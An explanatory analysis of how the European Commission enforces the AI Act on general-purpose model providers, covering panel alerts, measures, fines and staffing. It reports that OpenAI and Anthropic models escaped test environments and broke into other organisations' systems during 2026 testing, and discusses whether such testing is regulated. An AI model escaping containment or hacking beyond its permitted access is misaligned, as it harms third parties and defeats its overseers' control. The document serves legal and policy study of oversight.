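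The list and the Panel are the most useful for an urgent evaluation because an open call takes time. The European Commission says the Panel's expertise includes capability evaluation, cyber offence and the security of providers. Most Panel members work in academia, so few can stop their other work at a week's notice to run tests full time. The Commission can use a procurement contract to bring in a whole team with its own software.

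If a Panel member who evaluates a model for the Commission is also working on a related task for the Panel, the Commission must check whether the member can still do that task impartially, and reassign it if not.

### Warnings from the Scientific Panel

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or should be classified as having systemic risk. An alert on the second ground could reveal a powerful model whose provider never notified the Commission. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the Panel's reasons.

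*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the Panel, 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, request measures or close the alert. The Office can delay the start of the two weeks by asking for more evidence.

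The Panel may find it harder to obtain evidence for an alert than to get the votes to pass it. To request documents from a provider, the member leading a task needs the support of at least a third of the Panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the AI Office obtains the documents, only the lead member and up to two colleagues may read them, so the other 57 might have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes an alert based on confidential documents much harder to pass than one based on published research.

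An alert is mainly useful for bringing the AI Office a question that its staff may have missed or postponed. The Commission can investigate without an alert, and it doesn't have to act when it receives one. The Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's public account of the meeting doesn't mention an alert.

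### Measures, commitments and urgent orders

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

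The list oddly omits Article 55, which sets the duties on systemic risk. If a provider did no adversarial testing, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but Article 93 doesn't clearly let the Commission order the tests. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* suggests that lawmakers wanted the duties to be enforceable through requests under Article 93, and the Commission would probably rely on it. It would be safer for the Commission to evaluate the model first and then require mitigation.

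In the invented example, a score of 62 would put the model in the tier with no margin. The provider might offer to verify the identity of customers who want the cyber functions and to block everyone else. The Commission could make this commitment binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. Both sides save time, but the public may never learn whether the original risk assessment was unlawful.

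In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. The Commission can even prevent a model from reaching the market. The AI Office may receive the Model Report only on release day, and this power partly makes up for that weakness if the Office learns of the danger earlier, for example in a dialogue.

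A provider could challenge such an order because the power to issue it appears in the Implementing Regulation, while the articles of the Act that authorise that regulation provide for detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards and don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's release. No court has settled the point, so an urgent order would be safest if it also met the conditions of Article 93.

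### Fines and the provider's defence

Article 101 of the AI Act caps the Commission's fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

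The fixed amount applies below a turnover of €500 million. It comes to 7.5% of turnover for the smallest company in the table, so the ceiling is proportionally harsher for small providers. The Commission must still set a proportionate fine within that ceiling, taking into account how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code or in a structured dialogue.

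The same maximum fine applies to breaching the Act, refusing a measure, refusing access, and failing to answer a request properly. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. If refusing access carried a smaller fine, a provider with something serious to hide might choose to pay it.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for more time. The Code treats 20 working days as the normal minimum for most model evaluations, but 21 days include only 15, so a provider that wants to respond to the Commission's test by running a new one will usually need an extension.

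The provider also receives the documents cited in the findings against it, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file. This restriction is sensible if the Office has compared several providers, because a company could otherwise learn how its competitors train and protect their models.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended on 31 July 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it on 24 August, the deadline would move from July to August 2031. Further requests could extend it to July 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

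### The first case

The Commission's first known use of these powers followed two incidents that became public in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The same day, Commission officials said they were already in talks with both companies, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo).

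The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

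The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the subjects of the requests as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The requests are not accusations, and the Office may also have had concerns about companies that didn't receive one.

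In October, Virkkunen gave more detail on what the Office was asking about. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the subjects included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office was thus asking about external evaluation, which Article 55 doesn't expressly require, less than three months after it gained its powers.

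On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Published accounts don't make clear how far the August questions had already covered the incidents.

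Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no proceedings. Opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

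Timing could complicate a fine. Both companies disclosed the incidents before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though the duties already applied. The Implementing Regulation doesn't address whether a fine can cover conduct from the duties' first year, before enforcement began. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a weakness that lasted beyond 2 August, such as test environments that a company still hadn't secured in September.

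### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them. The companies' side can rely on the clear wording of Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and of the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, an unreleased model isn't yet the kind of model that Chapter V regulates, so its developer can't have breached that chapter's duties.

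The purpose of the law supports the same conclusion. The Act regulates a market, and the European Commission has explained that the rules apply to providers that place models on that market. Companies also need to be able to run dangerous tests. If every failed experiment could lead to a fine, they might test less, or only where they expect nothing to go wrong.

However, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The best support for this view is the word "development" in Article 55 and the Commission's position that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. If the Act covered nothing before release, it would not apply to a test in which a company let a model break into hospital computer systems, even if the company put the same model on sale a month later.

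The companies can answer that "development" describes where a risk comes from, not when the duty applies. A bias acquired in training is a risk from development, and the provider has to deal with it before release, but that doesn't make every training or test run a regulated activity. This reading is plausible and gives the word a purpose without overriding the exclusion in Article 2.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Although the models reached real companies, an accidental escape from a simulation isn't obviously such a trial. The Commission could argue that a company that connects a hacking test to the internet is testing outside the laboratory, whatever it intended. That argument would depend on how each test was set up.

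The answer may also depend on which models took part.

| The model at the time of the incident | Argument that the duties applied | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Its provider has to assess risks throughout its life, including later tests | The test may have used a modified version that nobody could buy |
| Unreleased, but later sold in the EU | Its life began with training, so the assessment must cover what happened in tests | Article 2 excluded the test when it took place |
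| Never released | Internal use counts if it is essential to a service or affects people's rights in the Union | A test is research, not use of the model |

The Commission's case is strong for a model already on sale and weak for one that never leaves the company. The October question about EU-based victims is also relevant here, because if a test exposed the personal data of people in the Union, it would be harder to call it a purely internal matter. However, the rule on internal use was not written with break-ins in mind.

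The Code gives the Commission limited help. Under Commitment 4, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to continue developing and using a model only if its risks are acceptable, which plainly covers the period before release. Breaching that commitment is a good reason to trust a signatory less, but it doesn't by itself prove a breach of Article 55.

The Commission may not need to win this argument in full. Both companies already sell models with systemic risk, and for those models it can ask whether the provider took the danger of escape into account and corrected its assessment after the incidents. The Commission would then judge how the company handled its released models, without treating the test itself as the offence. Companies would still be free to run risky tests on models they never intend to sell, and only a ruling of the Court of Justice or a change in the law could firmly close that gap.

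### Staff, money and time

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The EU is expanding the Office, which has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels will produce useful evidence, but reviewing it will take staff time.

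Christoph describes a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the 40 safety staff are the right starting point, the Office would have to add 30 people a year for four years and keep everyone it already has, while competing for staff with the companies it supervises.

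One large dispute could reduce the Commission's supervision of other companies, as a rough calculation shows. The evaluation unit now has 36 people, but the other figures here are invented. Suppose that half of the unit tests models while the rest read reports and deal with providers, and that each tester has ten working months a year. That gives 180 months of work. If a thorough evaluation of one model takes six people three months, or 18 months of work, the unit can do ten a year. If a company contests the Commission's findings and six testers spend the year on that case, the unit can complete only six evaluations.

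The Office can relieve its shortage of testers by hiring contractors through the procurement route in the Implementing Regulation. Contractors are less useful for deciding what a result means in law or defending it against a provider's lawyers. They also need supervision, so 20 outside testers don't replace 20 officials. With a limited budget, the Office would do best to contract out specialised work it seldom needs, such as tests for biological weapons risks, and hire permanent staff for the work that every case requires.

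Enforcement could take years, judging by the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, but fined the company only in December 2025. Christoph thinks the early proceedings still mattered because other platforms began to take their duties more seriously. The team that ran them was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience with competition law.

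A similar delay would be worse for AI models. Two years after a breach, the provider will probably have replaced the model several times, and a fine would punish past conduct without protecting anyone from that model. The AI Office therefore has good reason to make early use of requests for information, binding commitments and, in urgent cases, interim measures, even if it expects to impose a fine later.

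### What the public doesn't know about evaluations

The Commission was discussing access to models even before August 2026. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI offered access to its newest model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Commission has not said publicly whether it accepted the offer, what its staff tested or what they found.

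The spokesperson's statement in December implies that the Commission had not formally demanded access to either company's models in response to the summer's incidents. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has evaluated any other model under Article 92, appointed outside experts, used employee-level access or had a provider's logging switched off.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A provider that knew the Office's test questions could prepare for them, and a detailed report on how to make a model attack a network would help attackers. But without revealing test questions or trade secrets, the Commission could publish how many evaluations it has started and finished, which of the four specified risks they covered, who carried them out, and how often the results differed from the providers' own. The Implementing Regulation doesn't require it to publish any of this.
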